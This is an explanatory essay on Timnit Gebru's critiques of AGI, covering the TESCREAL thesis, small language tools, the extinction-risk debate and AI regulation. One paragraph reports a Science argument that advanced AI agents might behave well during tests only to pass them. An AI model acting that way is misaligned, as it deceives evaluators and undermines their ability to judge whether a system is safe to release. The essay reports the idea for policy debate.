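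An earlier version of MAI-DxO coordinated general-purpose language models. If the new version does too, a developer can train a model without a defined task and give it one afterwards. Microsoft specified the inputs, the permitted actions and the correct answers, as Gebru asks engineers to do, but it did so at the end of the process. The result was far from the "subpar" tool she expects from one giant model.

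The study still leaves a hospital with questions. Simulated patients don't forget symptoms or lie about drinking, and generalists would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist. A hospital would also need to know what happened in the 17% of hard cases that the system got wrong, since an unnecessary scan does less harm than sending home someone with a treatable cancer. Good results on diagnosis are also no evidence that the same underlying models give safe advice on drug doses.

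Narrow tools can fail in the same way. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had one task and a clear standard for success. A defined task makes a meaningful test possible, but someone still has to test the tool on the kind of patients it will be used for and choose a measure with construct validity.

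Some researchers who worry about extinction have a similar concern about testing. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued in Science in 2024 that regulators should prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". They meant advanced agents that plan far ahead and might behave well during a test in order to pass it. Gebru would reject that description of a machine, but both arguments imply that a good test score isn't always enough to justify releasing a system.

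### Seven movements and eugenics

The historical argument began when Torres and Gebru kept having to list several ideologies after each name in their draft, as Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, had links to all seven ideologies. Torres and Gebru used the acronym TESCREAL to save space.

| Movement | Central idea |
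|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human bodies and minds. |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s. |
| Singularitarianism | A machine smarter than people will improve itself until it far surpasses them. |
| Cosmism | Humanity's descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe. |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason better. The community grew up around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. |
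| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible. |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future should count heavily in moral decisions. |

Gebru traces AGI back to eugenics through transhumanism. Early eugenicists tried to change a population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Later eugenicists hoped to change people within one generation, through genetic engineering and other technology. Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley was promoting the idea. Gebru said she was surprised by how direct the link to AI was. She found the hope of creating beings beyond humanity in the writings of Ben Goertzel, who co-edited an early book on AGI.

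Gebru and Torres also argued that eugenicist attitudes survive, pointing to a preoccupation with IQ and to favourable references to Charles Murray, whose work on intelligence and race they regard as scientific racism. The last link is money from billionaires who, in Gebru and Torres's account, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Jaiswal lists Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among them.

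Torres has since restated the thesis in a reference entry, *TESCREAL*, and others have built on it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to argue that the "humanity" AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

### What the critics say

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the movements share premises, such as the belief that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from ours can spread to the stars, just as American Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in living forever. Brennan complains, mostly about Torres, that people who use the label treat anyone who holds one of these beliefs as though they held them all. The futurist David Wood objects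 in *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine, that the label reduces a diverse set of ideas to a stereotype.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and their opponents, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. They disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs. The acronym is therefore defensible as a description of some leading figures, but it's much less useful for policy, where the main decision is whether to stop AI development or speed it up.

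The other common objection is that an idea's origins don't make it false. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and Gebru's street-image study reported its results as correlations. Gebru and Torres can answer that they describe present attitudes as well as old ones. But then they need evidence that those attitudes affect what companies build. Narrow systems also complicate their case, because the products tested in *Gender Shades* failed on darker-skinned women although none was an attempt at AGI.

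*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it. Someone can reject the version whose supporters look forward to posthumans in space and still want AI systems to be safe.

The bundle best explains the early years of the AGI race, when believers founded or funded several laboratories before there was much money to make. It explains less about 2026, when technology companies invest enormous sums and shareholders who have never heard of cosmism can want a return.

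### Small tools for particular languages

Instead of general-purpose AI, Gebru favors many modest systems, each made by people who know the setting. Te Hiku Media, for example, gathers its own recordings of the Māori language. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work must serve Māori people first. Its staff also told the company that outsiders had beaten the language out of their grandparents and now wanted to sell it back to them.

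Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP, which works on Ghanaian ones, both told Gebru that large companies' announcements hurt them. After Meta presented No Language Left Behind, a model that translates 200 languages, 55 of them African, some investors advised small firms to close. Potential customers told the firms to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru therefore proposed a federation in which the groups share data and offer customers a single interface.

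A federation would have technical problems of its own. Translating directly between 55 languages requires 55 × 54, or 2,970, directions. Going through English reduces this to 110, but errors accumulate over the two steps. If each step translates 90% of sentences correctly, and the second never repairs a mistake from the first, 81% of sentences end up correct.

The evidence on translation quality favours the small groups, but it is old. In 2021 Lesan published its own evaluation, in which human raters scored its translations between Amharic, Tigrinya and English above those of Google and Microsoft in all six directions. Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT MT*, found that ChatGPT did worse than conventional translation software in 84.1% of the 204 languages they covered, with particularly poor results for African languages. The conventional software included Meta's 200-language model,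 so this result is stronger evidence for systems built for translation than for small systems.

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models many times since then, and the largest systems have probably improved more than Lesan could afford to. A useful comparison in 2026 would have native speakers rate translations of the same health leaflets and legal letters without knowing which system produced them. Even if the large models translated better, Te Hiku would still have a reason to exist, because part of its purpose is to keep control of the recordings.

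Gebru's argument is stronger on cost. DAIR calculated that its own computing cluster would cost a one-time $400,000, while equivalent cloud services would cost almost $2 million a year. At those prices, DAIR would recover the cost of the cluster in under three months, not counting electricity and staff.

### Which harms come first?

Gebru disagreed with people who fear extinction from AI years before ChatGPT was released. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

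The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Musk's foundation had helped to fund, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In its letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support, but that paper's four listed authors objected. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour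 practices. Mitchell also complained, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4".

Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat.

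Gebru first heard the case for this priority from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference. As she recalls it, the argument was that even a minuscule chance of extinction outweighs everything else because so many people could live in the future. Brennan replies that hardly anyone relies on minuscule chances. People who worry about AI generally expect very powerful systems soon. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive would be 80 million. But no one can measure that chance the way an insurer measures the risk of fire, so most of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is.

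The dispute is therefore more factual than moral, as Brennan also says of the one about longtermists and climate change. Gebru dismisses the "machine god" as a fantasy. That was easier to do in 2021, before an AI system had disproved a major conjecture in geometry. A system that can do research-level mathematics need not be able, or inclined, to harm anyone. But saying that current systems only predict text is no longer a good enough answer to forecasts of much more capable ones.

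Her supporters also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim through survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about harms such as bias. However, the experiments measured public concern, which is not limited in the way that a legislature's time or a foundation's money is.

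### Is it regulatory capture?

Gebru has also questioned the motive for the warnings. In an October interview with Amy Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she said that technology leaders advertise their products as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said. The term describes an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it.

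Gebru told Duran that the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the rhetoric to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, but said the companies were also using it as an excuse not to hold the sales. Because her theory accounts for both outcomes, it is hard to test by watching the stock market, and lobbying is a better test.

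Some of the AI companies' conduct fits Gebru's account well. In June 2023, weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the draft AI Act while he publicly called for regulation. The company had argued that a general-purpose model was not in itself high-risk. On 29 September 2026, executives including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined President Trump in signing voluntary safety standards.

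Two weeks after Gebru's interview, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), under the bill the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

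The "backlash" in that headline came from AI safety advocates, who called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The best reply to Gebru's charge is that many of the people who warn of extinction don't run AI companies and often want rules that the companies resist. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

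The main proposals before Congress would also restrain companies, though to different degrees. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Notable feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards |
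| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three is law, and companies could still weaken them. An established firm might also welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller rivals, which is another form of capture. New York's RAISE Act limits that danger, and poses little threat to a small firm like Lesan, because its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

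So the charge fits several companies' conduct, but not the extinction warnings as a whole. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects both Trump's claim that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People on either side could accept that position.

### Measures that both sides support

Gebru and safety researchers agreed on watermarks as early as 2023. They might also agree on independent testing, since Gebru wants outsiders to check companies' claims and safety researchers want evaluators to examine models for dangerous abilities. They would run different tests, but both need access that companies can now refuse.

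The most striking overlap is on liability. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute behind the pause letter, proposes in Keep the Future Human that developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI face strict, joint and several liability. A victim wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, and could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Aguirre also wants companies to build trustworthy tools instead of AGI, which is close to what Gebru recommends.

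Gebru calls on courts to apply existing laws to products already on sale. Aguirre's rule would not replace those laws, because it covers only the most advanced systems. A patient harmed by an invented sentence in a Whisper transcript would still have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.
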